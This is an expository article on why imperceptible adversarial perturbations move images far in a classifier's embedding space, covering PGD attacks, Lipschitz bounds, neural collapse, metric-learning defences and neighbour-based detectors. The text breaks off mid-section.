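# Why small perturbations move an input far in a classifier's embedding space, and why cross-entropy training does not prevent it

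## Embeddings, neighbourhoods and the training loss

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". Most classifiers today are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic operations whose settings, called parameters, are learned from labelled pictures. Before choosing a label, the network computes a list of numbers, often a few hundred, called the picture's embedding or representation. Pictures of the same kind of thing usually get similar embeddings.

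An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a network that classified the original correctly misclassifies the altered copy. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They altered randomly chosen photographs until AlexNet, a well-known classifier of the time, labelled each one an ostrich. Adversarial examples also matter for embeddings, because engineers often use the distance between two embeddings to estimate how alike two pictures look. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) pointed out that this practice is questionable if two pictures that nobody can tell apart belong to different classes in the network's representation.

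Su, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness*, trained networks on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small colour images in ten classes, until they classified every training image correctly. The embeddings of those images then formed ten tight clusters, one per class. They then changed each colour value in each training image by at most 8 of its 255 brightness steps, choosing the changes to make the network assign the image to the next class on the list, which for cats is deer. Every attack succeeded. A person still sees a cat in an altered cat photograph, but its embedding points in almost the same direction as the deer embeddings, even though the network was trained on the original photograph with the right label. Random noise of a similar size hardly disturbed the clusters.

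### The classifier and its loss

Write h(x) for the embedding of an input x, taken at the last layer before the class scores. One linear layer turns it into scores, one per class:

z(x) = W · h(x) + b

These scores are the logits, and the network predicts the class with the highest logit. W is a table of weights with one row, wₖ, for each class k, and b adds a constant to each score. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one: pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ).

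The usual recipe for training is empirical risk minimisation (ERM). It means choosing the parameters θ that make the average loss over the N training examples as small as possible:

minimise over θ: (1/N) · Σᵢ loss(xᵢ, tᵢ)

Here tᵢ is the true label of the training example xᵢ. ERM has been very successful at producing classifiers that do well on new inputs from the same source. However, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) observed in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that it often fails to produce classifiers that withstand adversarial examples.

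For classifiers the loss is usually cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the true label. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, rewrote it in a form that makes its behaviour easier to see:

loss(x, t) = −log pₜ(x) = log(1 + Σ exp(zₖ(x) − zₜ(x))), with the sum over every class k other than t

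The cross-entropy loss depends only on the differences between class scores. With two classes, the loss is about 0.69 when the scores tie and about 0.018 when the true class leads by 4. It keeps falling as the lead grows.

### How big is a small perturbation?

A perturbation δ is whatever the attacker adds to the input. Its size depends on the norm. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value, while the ℓ₂ or Euclidean norm is ordinary straight-line distance:

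‖δ‖∞ = maxᵢ |δᵢ| and ‖δ‖₂ = √(Σᵢ δᵢ²)

The perturbation budget ε is the largest size the attacker may use, in a stated norm. For an input x that the network classifies correctly as t, the point x + δ is an adversarial example when

‖δ‖ ≤ ε and zₖ(x + δ) > zₜ(x + δ) for some class k other than t.

On CIFAR-10 the usual ℓ∞ budget is 8/255, on a scale where 0 is black and 1 is full brightness. Each image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, which makes 3,072 values. The longest perturbation within the budget changes every value by 8/255, and its Euclidean length is √3,072 × 8/255, or about 1.74. Turning a single black pixel white changes three values by 1, so its length is √3, or about 1.73. Although the two changes are almost equally long, the white pixel is easy to see, while hardly anyone can see a change of 8/255 spread across the whole image. Budgets set directly in the Euclidean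 norm tend to be smaller. Su and colleagues, for example, used 128/255, or about 0.50.

The random noise that Su and colleagues added had a standard deviation of 8/255 per value, so by the same arithmetic its typical length was also about 1.74. The noise was typically at least as long as the attacks, but it had almost no effect. Length alone therefore can't explain why the cat's embedding moved to the deer cluster, and the direction of the change must matter a great deal.

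To find a bad direction, an attacker can use the network's own gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss changes with each input value. Projected gradient descent (PGD) does this over and over:

xₙ₊₁ = Π( xₙ + α · sign(∇ₓ loss(xₙ, t)) ), starting from x₀ = x

At each step the attacker computes the gradient, keeps only its signs, and moves every value by α in the direction that raises the loss. The operation Π then moves any value outside the budget back to its edge. Su and colleagues took ten steps of 2/255, so without Π a value could have moved 20/255 from its original. To aim at a chosen class, as with the cat and the deer, the attacker replaces t with the target label and subtracts the step instead of adding it.

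A single step is sometimes enough to change the label. Goodfellow and colleagues changed the label that the network GoogLeNet gave to a photograph by taking one step of size 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest brightness difference an 8-bit image file can record.

### Two meanings of "neighbourhood"

The idea that a good network should keep an input's neighbourhood together is ambiguous, because researchers use "neighbourhood" in two senses. It can mean the ε-ball, which contains every point within the perturbation budget of x, including images no camera could produce. It can also mean the few training examples nearest to x, which are real images and can lie well outside the ball.

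Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured the distances between real images of different classes. The closest pair of CIFAR-10 training images with different labels is 0.212 apart in the ℓ∞ norm, almost seven times the perturbation budget ε of 0.031. The ε-ball around a training image therefore contains no training image of another class, and two such balls around images of different classes do not overlap. A network could embed all its training images sensibly and still embed other points in every ball in strange places.

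Wei, Zhou and Wu (2023), in *Beyond Empirical Risk Minimization*, use both meanings of neighbourhood. They want predictions to stay stable inside the ball, but the term they add to the training loss compares each image with its nearest training examples (eight, in their main experiments without adversarial training). They use a second, already trained network to determine which images are near. They connect the two meanings with a limiting argument that if training examples were extremely dense around x, controlling the distances between them would also keep predictions stable inside the ball. They concede that this is an idealisation and hardly practical. Measurements from Yang and colleagues show plenty of empty space, at least between images of different classes.

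### When a prediction cannot change

How far must an input move before the prediction can change? That depends on how steep the network is nearby. The local Lipschitz constant L is the largest ratio of output change to input change within some radius r of x. Yang and colleagues apply it to each output separately, so that for every class k and every perturbation with ‖δ‖ ≤ r,

|zₖ(x + δ) − zₖ(x)| ≤ L · ‖δ‖.

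Call the difference between the top score and the runner-up the gap. If t is the top class, the prediction cannot change for any perturbation shorter than gap/(2L). The proof takes two lines:

zₜ(x + δ) ≥ zₜ(x) − L‖δ‖, while zₖ(x + δ) ≤ zₖ(x) + L‖δ‖ for every other class k.

Hence zₜ(x + δ) − zₖ(x + δ) ≥ gap − 2L‖δ‖, which is positive whenever ‖δ‖ < gap/(2L).

The factor of 2 covers the worst case, in which the top class's score falls while a competing class's score rises. The argument works in any norm, as long as L and δ use the same one. As Hein and Andriushchenko point out, the bound L holds only inside the ball of radius r where it was established, so the guaranteed radius is the smaller of r and gap/(2L).

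Suppose the network gives the cat photograph a score of 9 for "cat", 5 for "deer" and less for every other class, so the gap is 4. Suppose also that L is 2 throughout a ball of radius 2 around the photograph, meaning that each score changes by at most 2 per unit of Euclidean distance. The guaranteed radius is then 4/(2 × 2) = 1. At a distance of 0.9, the cat score is still at least 7.2 and the deer score at most 6.8, but at a distance of 1 both could be 7. This guarantee covers the Euclidean budget of 0.50, but not every change within 8/255 per value, since some of those have length 1.74. If L were 20, the radius would shrink to 0.1, and an attacker could exceed it by changing 11 of the 3,072 values by 8/255 each.

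Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018) proved in *Lipschitz-Margin Training* that, in the Euclidean norm, the radius rises to gap/(√2 · L) when L bounds the movement of the whole vector of logits rather than each logit separately. The radius is larger because lowering one logit and raising another by the same amount moves the vector farther than changing either alone. With the numbers above, and L = 2 in this stronger sense, the radius would be about 1.41.

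These radii are only lower bounds, and how informative they are depends on how well one knows L. Computing the exact constant for a whole network is intractable in general, so researchers often multiply together bounds for the separate layers. For AlexNet, Szegedy and colleagues listed eight such bounds, between 2.75 and 11, whose product is roughly 790,000. They were careful to add that a large bound does not prove that adversarial examples exist, whereas a small one can rule them out. On a small network with ordinary training, Tsuzuku and colleagues found that their computed bound was about 40 times the steepest overall slope they could find. The radius based on the local slope came much closer: the smallest perturbation that actually fooled the network was only about 1.8 times as long. (They estimated the slopes from the largest gradients they found, so these ratios are approximate.)

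### A large displacement is not the same as a changed label

A large L alone does not show that a classifier is fragile. Multiplying all the logits in the example by ten makes the scores 90 and 50, the gap 40 and L 20, so the guaranteed radius is still 40/(2 × 20) = 1. The highest score is still the highest at every input, so the decision boundary does not move. *Pay attention to your loss* (Béthune, Boissin and colleagues, 2021) uses the same argument to scale logits down. Dividing the logits of any network by its Lipschitz constant gives a network with a constant of at most 1, the same accuracy and the same resistance to attack.

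The rescaling changes the loss but not the prediction on any input, clean or perturbed. With only these two classes, the loss is 0.018 for a lead of 4 and about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ for a lead of 40.

Raw distances between embeddings have the same defect, since one can multiply every embedding by ten and divide the last layer's weights by ten without changing a single score. Displacement therefore means the distance between the embeddings of an input and of its perturbed copy, divided by a typical distance between clean embeddings. That ratio survives the rescaling. Even so, a large displacement need not change the label. When the embedding moves from h(x) to h(x + δ), the lead of class t over class k changes by

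(wₜ − wₖ) · (h(x + δ) − h(x)).

If the embedding moves at right angles to wₜ − wₖ, the lead stays the same however far it moves. For the prediction to change to class k, the embedding has to move in the direction of wₖ − wₜ by at least the original lead divided by the length of wₜ − wₖ. The embedding can therefore move a long way without changing the label, though every label change requires some movement.

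### Smoothness and "pockets"

Before 2013, it was reasonable to assume that a network gives the correct class a high probability at every point within a small enough radius of a training input. Szegedy and colleagues stated this assumption explicitly. Many older machine learning methods rely on this kind of smoothness. The assumption also suits vision, because imperceptible changes to a picture don't normally change what it shows.

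They found that deep networks violate it at radii far too small for a person to notice. They found a misclassified input that was hard to tell from the original for every sample they tried on every network they studied. Many of these inputs also fooled other networks. They described such inputs as low-probability "pockets" around the examples that are hard to find by random sampling.

Their experiments on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, fit that description. For one small network, perturbations with a root-mean-square size of 0.058 per pixel reduced its accuracy on the training images to zero. Gaussian noise of size 0.1 caused no errors, and noise of size 0.3 caused an error rate of 5%.

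Szegedy and colleagues also suggested that the pockets might be dense, like the rational numbers on a line, so that nearly every test image has one close by. The pockets can't literally be dense, because a network with a finite L has a ball free of adversarial examples, however tiny, around every input it classifies correctly with a positive gap. The pockets could still be rare under random sampling and yet close to almost every image, but Szegedy and colleagues said they did not know how often the pockets occur.

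### Four views of the cause

Researchers have offered four main explanations for why the pockets exist and why embeddings move so far inside them. According to Wei and colleagues, ERM with cross-entropy treats each training example separately, and nothing in the loss requires the network to keep the embeddings of neighbouring inputs close together. Others argue that many networks fit the training data and that gradient descent selects fragile ones even where more robust ones exist. A third group holds that the perturbations contain faint patterns that people don't see or use but that do help to predict the other label. The fourth explanation is geometric, and holds that an image has thousands of values, so many tiny changes can add up to a large one, and that almost every image lies close to the region of some other class.

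## How far perturbed inputs move inside a network

### What the weights allow

The earliest figures describe how far an embedding could move, not how far any embedding did move. They are the eight AlexNet bounds by Szegedy and colleagues from the previous section, each of which limits how much one layer can stretch a change in its input. A typical layer multiplies its input by a table of weights W, adds a constant b, and replaces every negative result with zero. When two inputs pass through the same layer, the constant cancels out, and replacing negative numbers with zero never pushes two numbers further apart. So for an input x and a change r,

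‖max(0, W(x + r) + b) − max(0, Wx + b)‖ ≤ ‖Wr‖ ≤ ‖W‖ · ‖r‖.

Here ‖W‖ is the largest singular value of W, which is the greatest factor by which W lengthens any vector. AlexNet's pooling layers, which keep only the largest value in each small patch, can't lengthen a change either.

AlexNet has five convolutional layers, which slide small pattern detectors across the picture. Their factors came to 2.75, 10, 7, 7.5 and 11. In the three fully connected layers, where every output depends on every input, the factors were 3.12, 4 and 4. A change that passes through all eight layers can therefore grow by at most

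2.75 × 10 × 7 × 7.5 × 11 × 3.12 × 4 × 4 ≈ 793,000.

The final 4 belongs to the layer that computes the class scores. Leaving it out gives a limit of about 198,000 for the embedding.

These numbers may be far larger than any growth that actually occurs. For example, suppose one layer takes a pair of positive numbers and multiplies the first by 10 and the second by 0.1, and the next layer does the opposite. Each layer has a factor of 10, so the product is 100, yet the two layers together return every pair unchanged. A change would grow 793,000 times in AlexNet only if, at every layer, it pointed in the direction that layer stretches most. The product therefore leaves open the possibility of a large displacement but doesn't show that one occurs. Judging whether a displacement is large also requires the typical distance between clean embeddings, which the product doesn't include. Showing that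 large displacements occur requires finding altered images that produce them and measuring how far their embeddings move.

### Giving one picture another picture's embedding

Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, went looking for such images directly. They took a source photograph and an unrelated guide photograph, and searched for an image I that looks like the source but has the guide's embedding:

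minimise over I: ‖h(I) − h(guide)‖² subject to ‖I − source‖∞ < δ

The search does not use class labels. In most experiments δ was 10 of the 255 brightness steps, slightly more than the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8. The main network was Caffenet, a close variant of AlexNet with an embedding of 4,096 values. It was trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 classes.

The search nearly always worked. On average, the altered image's distance from the guide was 12% of the distance between the source and the guide. Even with δ at 5, the average was 32%. With δ at 10, 92% of the altered images ended up farther from their source than two ordinary images of the source's class typically are from each other.

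The altered images also had mostly the same nearest neighbours as their guides. For 100 pairs of photographs, Sabour and colleagues listed the three nearest neighbours of the altered image and of the guide. On Caffenet, the two lists were identical in 71% of cases and shared at least two images in 95%. On GoogLeNet, the figures were 87% and 100%. In another test with 100 pairs, Caffenet gave the altered image the guide's label 95% of the time and never gave it the source's label, although the search hadn't used labels.

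Much of this is specific to the network under attack. When Sabour and colleagues showed the altered images to other networks, those networks misclassified 54% on average, but usually not as the guide's class. An alteration that moves an image to the guide's position in the attacked network often moves it to a different wrong position in another network.

Sabour and colleagues replaced the network with its linear approximation around the source image and ran the same search. The resulting images all stayed at least 80% of the original distance from the guide. Large movements of this kind therefore seem to depend on the network's nonlinearity, not only on its slope at the source.

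Sabour and colleagues also repeated the search on networks with random weights. With orthonormal random weights, the remaining distance was 34% for δ = 5 and 12% for δ = 10, almost the same as in the trained network. With ordinary random weights, it was 52% and 26%. They suggested that the architecture itself may be a significant factor, so training may not be the only cause. But an untrained network hasn't learned to sort pictures into classes, so moving from one picture's embedding to another's doesn't cross from one learned class to another.

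With low-resolution pictures and handwritten digits, Sabour and colleagues sometimes had to allow changes so large that traces of the guide became visible. Their method also often failed at the embedding layer of a Caffenet fine-tuned on a narrow collection of photographs sorted by style.

### Attacks that aim only at the label

Sabour and colleagues chose perturbations to move the embedding, so it is not very surprising that it moved. Most attackers only want a wrong label. As the previous section showed, changing the label requires some movement towards the wrong class, but the embedding could stop just past the decision boundary.

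*Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Adversarial Examples* (2017) compares adversarial images with real ones at the last convolutional layer, using two ratios that would average 1 if the attack left the images' representations consistent with those of real images. Many adversarial images were farther than normal from real images of their original class, and the great majority were much closer than normal to real images of the target class.

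*Metric Learning for Adversarial Robustness* (Mao, Zhong and colleagues, 2019) examined the same movement under PGD by plotting CIFAR-10 embeddings with t-SNE, which draws high-dimensional points in two dimensions and tries to keep neighbours together. In an undefended network, altered images of trucks that were misclassified as birds landed in the middle of the bird cluster. Altered images of deer split into separate groups according to the wrong label they received. Such plots are useful for showing which points mix, but the distances in them can be misleading.

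A NeurIPS (2019) reviewer wrote in a published review that the shift towards the false class didn't seem at all surprising. That is fair about the direction, but the distance is more informative. Mao and colleagues measured it for networks with some defence, using the angle between embeddings as the distance. They divided the average distance between misclassified images and real images of the false class by the average distance among those real images. A ratio of 1 means that the misclassified images are, on average, as close to the real images as the real images are to one another.

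On CIFAR-10, the ratio was 1.05 for a network with adversarial training (training on perturbed images). On Tiny ImageNet, which has small photographs in 200 classes, it was 0.99. Even in these adversarially trained networks, successful attacks put images about as close to the false class as its genuine members. On MNIST the ratio was 1.29, so the altered digits stayed nearer the edge of the false class. Mao and colleagues interpret their figures as showing that stronger attacks tend to push images further into the false class. That holds for all three of their training methods on Tiny ImageNet, but only for plain adversarial training on CIFAR-10.

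Their remedy was to train the distances directly. Metric learning is the general name for training a network so that distances between embeddings reflect similarity. For each altered image a, they picked a clean image p of the same class and a clean image n of another class, and added this term to the loss:

max(0, D(a, p) − D(a, n) + α)

D is the distance between two embeddings. The term is zero once the altered image is closer to its own class than to the other class by at least the margin α. Training uses the closest wrong-class image in a small batch as n, because most wrong-class images are already so far away that the term would be zero.

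The table gives the results on CIFAR-10 for perturbations of up to 8/255. The attack was PGD with 20 steps, restarted 20 times from random points.

| Training | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.0% | 0% |
| Adversarial | 87.1% | 45.2% |
| Adversarial, with a random wrong-class image | 81.0% | 45.6% |
| Adversarial, with the closest wrong-class image | 86.2% | 50.0% |

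The gain is modest, and nearly all of it depends on choosing the closest image from a wrong class. On Tiny ImageNet, the method added less than one percentage point to the best earlier result. Every version also included adversarial training, so the experiment doesn't show how well the distance term would work alone.

The distance term did make the embeddings more orderly. When Mao and colleagues classified each altered CIFAR-10 image by a vote among its 50 nearest neighbours, the vote was right 51.7% of the time, compared with 47.5% after plain adversarial training. In one example, the pictures retrieved for an altered photograph of a plane showed trucks with the adversarially trained network, but planes with the network that used the distance term. *Boosting Adversarial Training with Hypersphere Embedding* (2020) objects that training on such triplets takes a lot of computation and can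 introduce biases when some classes have more images than others. Mao and colleagues' timings support the first objection, since a training step took about three times as long when they searched 2,000 images for the closest one as when they drew one at random.

### Neural collapse and the leap between classes

The movement of attacked images is clearest in networks whose clean embeddings form a very simple pattern. Papyan, Han and Donoho described this pattern in 2020 and named it neural collapse. It appears when training continues long after the network stops making mistakes on the training images.

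Write μ_c for the average embedding of class c, μ_G for the average over all classes, and C for the number of classes. Su and colleagues define neural collapse by four tendencies:

- The embeddings of each class shrink to a single point: h(x) → μ_c for every training image x in class c.
- The class averages, measured from μ_G, become equally long and spread as far apart as they can. The cosine of the angle between any two of them approaches −1/(C − 1).
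- The last layer's weights for each class line up with that class's average: w_c/‖w_c‖ → (μ_c − μ_G)/‖μ_c − μ_G‖.
- The network's prediction becomes the class whose average is nearest to the embedding.

With ten classes the cosine is −1/9, so any two class averages are about 96 degrees apart.

Su and colleagues trained two kinds of convolutional network for 400 passes through the data, long enough for the pattern to form. They then attacked the training images with PGD, at first without choosing a target class. When they grouped the altered images by true label, the pattern disappeared completely. When they grouped them by the label the network gave them after the attack, each group's average embedding pointed almost in the direction of the matching clean class. Su and colleagues stress that this wasn't bound to happen, because an untargeted attack only pushes an image away from its true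 label and could have left the embedding between classes.

The measures of neural collapse assume classes of equal size, but the untargeted attacks had sent more images to some classes than to others. Su and colleagues therefore used the targeted attacks described in the previous section. These move all of each class's images to the next class on the list, and the last class's images to the first, so every class receives as many images as it loses.

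With the classes balanced, the averages of the altered images were again spread evenly in angle, and they nearly lined up with the clean averages of their target classes. Su and colleagues call this movement "cluster leaping". However, the new averages had unequal lengths, and the altered images were more scattered around them. The paper's introduction describes the altered points as landing almost exactly on the target's average, but the detailed results support this only for the direction of the embedding, not for its length.

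Suppose the embedding of an altered cat image landed exactly on the average embedding for deer. With ten classes, the distance between two class averages is √(2 + 2/9), or about 1.49, times the length of one of them. Almost any clean cat and clean deer are also this far apart. Two training images picked at random belong to different classes nine times out of ten, so this is the typical distance between clean embeddings as well. Relative to that typical distance, the displacement is therefore about 1. Two clean cats have almost identical embeddings, however different the photographs look, so an invisible change to a cat photograph would move its embedding much farther than swapping the photograph for one of a different cat.

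Su and colleagues got similar results on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and on a ten-class selection from ImageNet. The damage to the pattern increased steadily as the attack budget rose from 2/255 to 8/255. The main measurements use training images. On test images, the clusters don't tighten in the same way even without an attack, so the regular geometry of the jump describes the images that the network has fitted best.

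Adversarial training removed the large shift in embeddings on the training set. Su and colleagues trained networks until they classified every clean and altered training image correctly, and found that both sets of embeddings collapsed around the same class directions, with the altered images somewhat more scattered. The angle between the clean and altered averages grew early in training, then shrank almost to zero. Choosing the nearest class average was then enough to classify the altered training images correctly. On test images, however, accuracy under attack was below 40%, and the altered images did not form this pattern.

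A network can also be robust without tight clusters. TRADES, a training method that penalises the network when its predictions for a clean image and its altered copy differ, produces robust networks and fitted the training data as well as adversarial training did. But Su and colleagues measured how far the embeddings fell short of full collapse, and the values were roughly ten times higher with TRADES than with adversarial training. The class averages also never reached the evenly spread arrangement.

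### Where in the network the movement happens

A perturbed image's displacement grows as the image passes through the layers that produce its embedding. Su and colleagues calculated class averages at each layer of ordinary networks and classified each perturbed image by the nearest average at that layer. In the early layers, this method was right about 40% of the time on both training and test images, although the networks' final answers for the perturbed training images were always wrong. The perturbed images were also clustered as tightly as the clean ones in those early layers.

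An early layer may look reliable only because the attacks in this experiment targeted the final class scores. An attack on that layer's averages could probably do more damage.

Sabour and colleagues did target particular layers. When they matched the guide at Caffenet's second convolutional layer with δ at 10 brightness steps, 66% of the original distance to the guide remained on average, compared with 12% at the embedding layer. With δ at 25, 45% remained. They also took images altered to match the guide's embedding and reconstructed pictures from the internal values of several layers. Reconstructions from lower layers looked more like the source, and those from higher layers looked more like the guide. An image's representation does seem harder to move in early layers, though an attacker can still move it a good part of the distance.

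### Displacement across 48 small networks

Ismalej, Cloninger and Mishne (2026), in *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness*, measured displacement in 48 small networks they trained on 1,000 MNIST digits. Three networks had ordinary training, and 45 had adversarial training with one of three attacks at one of five budgets. Each embedding had 64 values. They calculated the average displacement for 1,000 test digits, and took the median distance between two clean embeddings as the typical distance. They also counted how often a digit's clean original was among the ten clean embeddings nearest to its altered version.

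All three attacks take a single step along the gradient. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues changes every pixel by the full budget wherever the brightness range allows. The other two attacks scale the whole gradient until its ℓ₂ or ℓ∞ norm equals the budget. In the ℓ∞ version, only the pixel with the steepest gradient changes by the full budget, so the attack is much weaker than FGSM at the same nominal budget.

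Under FGSM at the largest budget, 32/255, the displacement was 0.414 in the ordinary networks, 0.300 in those trained on the scaled ℓ∞ attack and 0.206 in those trained on FGSM. Ismalej and colleagues made 45 such comparisons, covering every kind of adversarial training, attack and budget they tested, and the average displacement was never larger in the adversarially trained networks than in the ordinary ones.

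Accuracy and geometry ranked the defences differently, however. If one tests each network on the attack it trained on, as is common, the networks trained on the scaled ℓ∞ attack lose the least accuracy and seem the most robust. Yet when Ismalej and colleagues averaged over all three attacks at the three largest budgets, these networks had the largest displacement of the three defended groups and kept the fewest originals among the ten neighbours. The figures for the largest budget explain a good deal of this:

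| Trained on | Average Euclidean length of that attack | Accuracy lost to that attack | Accuracy lost to FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 2.63 | 32.6 points | 32.6 points |
| Scaled ℓ₂ attack | 1.50 | 39.8 points | 41.2 points |
| Scaled ℓ∞ attack | 0.64 | 17.3 points | 72.1 points |
| Clean images only | – | – | 85.6 points |

The networks in the third row did well because they faced an easier attack, with perturbations only about a quarter as long as FGSM's. Under FGSM they lost far more accuracy than the other defended networks, which fits their larger displacement. The disagreement therefore comes mostly from comparing scores on unequal tests, a problem Ismalej and colleagues point out themselves. It isn't good evidence that a network can stay accurate while its embeddings move far.

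The displacements above also come from a projection, because Ismalej and colleagues took their main measurements after reducing the 64 values to three coordinates with a method called M-PHATE. For the ordinary networks under FGSM at 16/255, the clean original was among the ten nearest neighbours for only 25% of the altered digits in the projection, but for 87% in the full 64 dimensions.

The same attack reduced accuracy from 89% to 30%, so about 60% of the digits must have gone from a right label to a wrong one. Only 13% no longer had their original among their ten nearest neighbours, so at least about 47% of the digits received a wrong label while their embeddings stayed close to where they started. In the case Su and colleagues found, by contrast, the whole image moved to another class.

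Several differences between the experiments could explain the contrast. Ismalej and colleagues used one-step attacks on small networks and simple digits, while Su and colleagues used ten-step attacks on large networks whose clusters had collapsed. Sabour and colleagues also had trouble with handwritten digits. Perturbed inputs often move far inside image classifiers, but a network can also fail without a large displacement.

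### Do an image's neighbours give it away?

If a perturbed cat image is embedded among deer images, it might be possible to detect the perturbation from the neighboring embeddings. Several detectors use this idea to try to flag suspicious inputs without changing the classifier.

Deep k-nearest neighbours finds the training images closest to the input at every layer and checks whether their labels agree. An altered cat image may be closest to cat images in the early layers and deer images in the late ones, and the method treats this disagreement as a warning.

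In *Adversarial Example Detection Using Latent Neighborhood Graph*, Abusnaina, Wu and colleagues use only the last hidden layer. They keep a reference collection of clean images and altered copies of them. For each new input, they retrieve its nearest neighbours from the collection and the neighbours of those neighbours, and connect them in a graph whose links depend on distance. A second neural network then uses the graph to classify the input as adversarial or clean. In a test on CIFAR-10 with FGSM, a simpler version of the graph with five neighbours per image gave a score of 99.5%. This is the chance that the detector rates a random adversarial image as more likely to be adversarial than a random clean one, so guessing would give 50%.

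Mao and colleagues also tried a simpler detector, which fits one Gaussian to each class's embeddings and rejects inputs that fit no class well. Training with their distance term raised the detector's score by up to 6.5 points over other robust training methods, because misclassified images stayed nearer the edge of the class they were wrongly assigned to.

A detector faces a much harder test when the attacker knows about it, because the attacker can then search for an image that fools the classifier and also has unremarkable neighbours. The altered images made by Sabour and colleagues already usually had the same nearest neighbours as the guide image, and by two statistical measures they fitted in with the real images around it. Images made to change only the label fitted in less well. A detector that looks only at clean neighbours in the last layer would be unlikely to flag an image with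 a copied embedding. Checking every layer makes the attack harder, because representations in the early layers are harder to move.

Abusnaina and colleagues report that an attack by Carlini and Wagner, which uses optimisation to search for small perturbations, can get past most of a group of earlier detectors, including one that measures how densely other embeddings surround the input. They report a detection performance above 80% for their own graph method against the strongest attack they could design with full knowledge of the system. In their plot of the embeddings under a full-knowledge version of the Carlini and Wagner attack, adversarial and clean images overlap considerably, which makes them difficult to separate. They tested their own detector, and an outside attacker might find a better way around it.

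## First view: the training loss leaves the space around examples unconstrained

The average training loss on CIFAR-10 has 50,000 terms, one for each training image, and each term depends only on the logits at that image. Perturbed copies of the images don't appear in the loss. On the first view, their embeddings can move so far because nothing in ordinary training constrains them. *mixup* (Zhang, Cisse and colleagues, 2017) states that the empirical risk "monitors the behaviour of f only at a finite set of n examples", where f is the network.

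Many training programs also add flipped and shifted copies of the images. This increases the number of training points, but a flipped cat photograph is still an ordinary photograph, so training on it does not constrain how the network responds to the unusual patterns an attacker would add.

### Two networks with the same loss

It is possible to write down two networks that have exactly the same training loss but behave very differently close to a training image. Let network A be well behaved around a cat photograph x, so that its embedding h_A stays near the average cat embedding, μ_cat, everywhere in the ε-ball of 8/255. Now pick a point p by raising or lowering every value of x by 4/255, and define a "bump" that is 1 at p and shrinks to zero at a distance of r = 3/255:

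bump(u) = max(0, 1 − ‖u − p‖∞ / r), for any input u

The photograph x is 4/255 away from p, so the bump is zero there. It is also zero at every training image of another class, because Yang and colleagues found that such images are at least 0.212 from x. If another cat image happens to lie very close to p, a different choice of which values to raise and lower avoids it. Network B has the same last layer as A and this embedding:

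h_B(u) = h_A(u) + bump(u) · (μ_deer − μ_cat)

The two networks have the same embedding, logits and loss at every training image. But at p, B's embedding is roughly μ_cat + (μ_deer − μ_cat) = μ_deer, so B classifies p as a deer. Moving from x to p stays within the perturbation budget, yet it moves B's embedding roughly the whole distance from cat to deer.

B is also an ordinary kind of network. The bump needs only subtraction, absolute values and maxima, and layers that replace negative numbers with zero can compute all of these. For example, |a| = max(0, a) + max(0, −a).

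One could put a similar bump next to every training image. An attacker could then fool B on the whole training set, even though B would have the same training loss as A and nearly the same accuracy on ordinary test images. Each bump occupies 3/8 of the width of the ε-ball in each of 3,072 directions, so its share of the ball's volume is (3/8)^3072, or less than 1 in 10^1308. Random noise would practically never land in it. The bumps closely resemble the "pockets" that Szegedy and colleagues described.

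Large networks can fit very irregular patterns, even though nobody builds them by adding bumps. Zhang and colleagues point out that a network for CIFAR-10 may have a million parameters for its 50,000 images. In one experiment, they gave 80% of the training images random labels. Ordinary training still fitted more than 99% of the images to their assigned labels, while the final error on test images was 73.9%. To fit a cat photograph labelled "truck", a network has to treat it differently from other cat photographs that look very much like it. Networks therefore have the capacity to form pockets, though this doesn't prove that they do so when the labels are right.

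### What lowers the loss

However far ahead the true class gets, cross-entropy never reaches zero. Suppose there are ten classes and the true class leads each of the others by the same amount. The loss is then log(1 + 9 · exp(−lead)):

| Lead of the true class | Loss |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.30 |
| 2 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0.059 |
| 10 | 0.00041 |
| 20 | 0.000000019 |

A network can always lower its loss a little more by separating the classes further, but keeping the embeddings of similar pictures close together does not in itself lower the loss. For example, a network might have two classes, embeddings of two values, and weights of (1, 0) for "cat" and (−1, 0) for "deer". The cat score then exceeds the deer score by twice the first value of the embedding. If two almost identical cat photographs both have the embedding (5, 0), the difference is 10 and each photograph has a loss of about 0.000045.

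Moving the second photograph to (5, 100) leaves its loss unchanged, even though the two embeddings are 100 apart. Moving it to (10, 100) raises its lead to 20 and makes its loss almost zero, so the total for the pair falls by about half. Cross-entropy contains no term for the distance between the two embeddings, and in this example it is lower for the network that separates them.

In practice, cross-entropy training usually keeps training images of the same class together, and long training even leads to neural collapse. But collapse gathers all cat images together regardless of how much they look alike, so the embedding loses information about which ones were similar.

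Beshkov, Verhellen and Lepperød (2022), in *Isometric Representations in Neural Networks Improve Robustness*, show the same effect on a much simpler problem. They trained a small network to tell apart two interlocked rings of points in three dimensions. With cross-entropy alone, the points of each ring bunched together and the ring shape disappeared. When they added a loss term that preserves distances within each ring, the network still separated the rings and kept those distances almost perfectly, so telling the rings apart didn't require losing their shape.

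### Adding neighbours to the loss

If the problem is that the loss has no term for neighbours, an obvious remedy is to add one. According to *Manifold attack* (2020), Weston and colleagues showed in 2008 that adding a structure-preserving term to a classifier's loss could improve its accuracy on new data. Wei and colleagues applied the idea to adversarial examples in a method called Local Structure Preserving regularisation.

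To measure how far apart two pictures are, they use MoCo, a network that learns from pictures without labels. Its training brings together the embeddings of two altered versions of the same picture, such as two crops, and pushes apart the embeddings of different pictures.

For each training image x, the method then works as follows:

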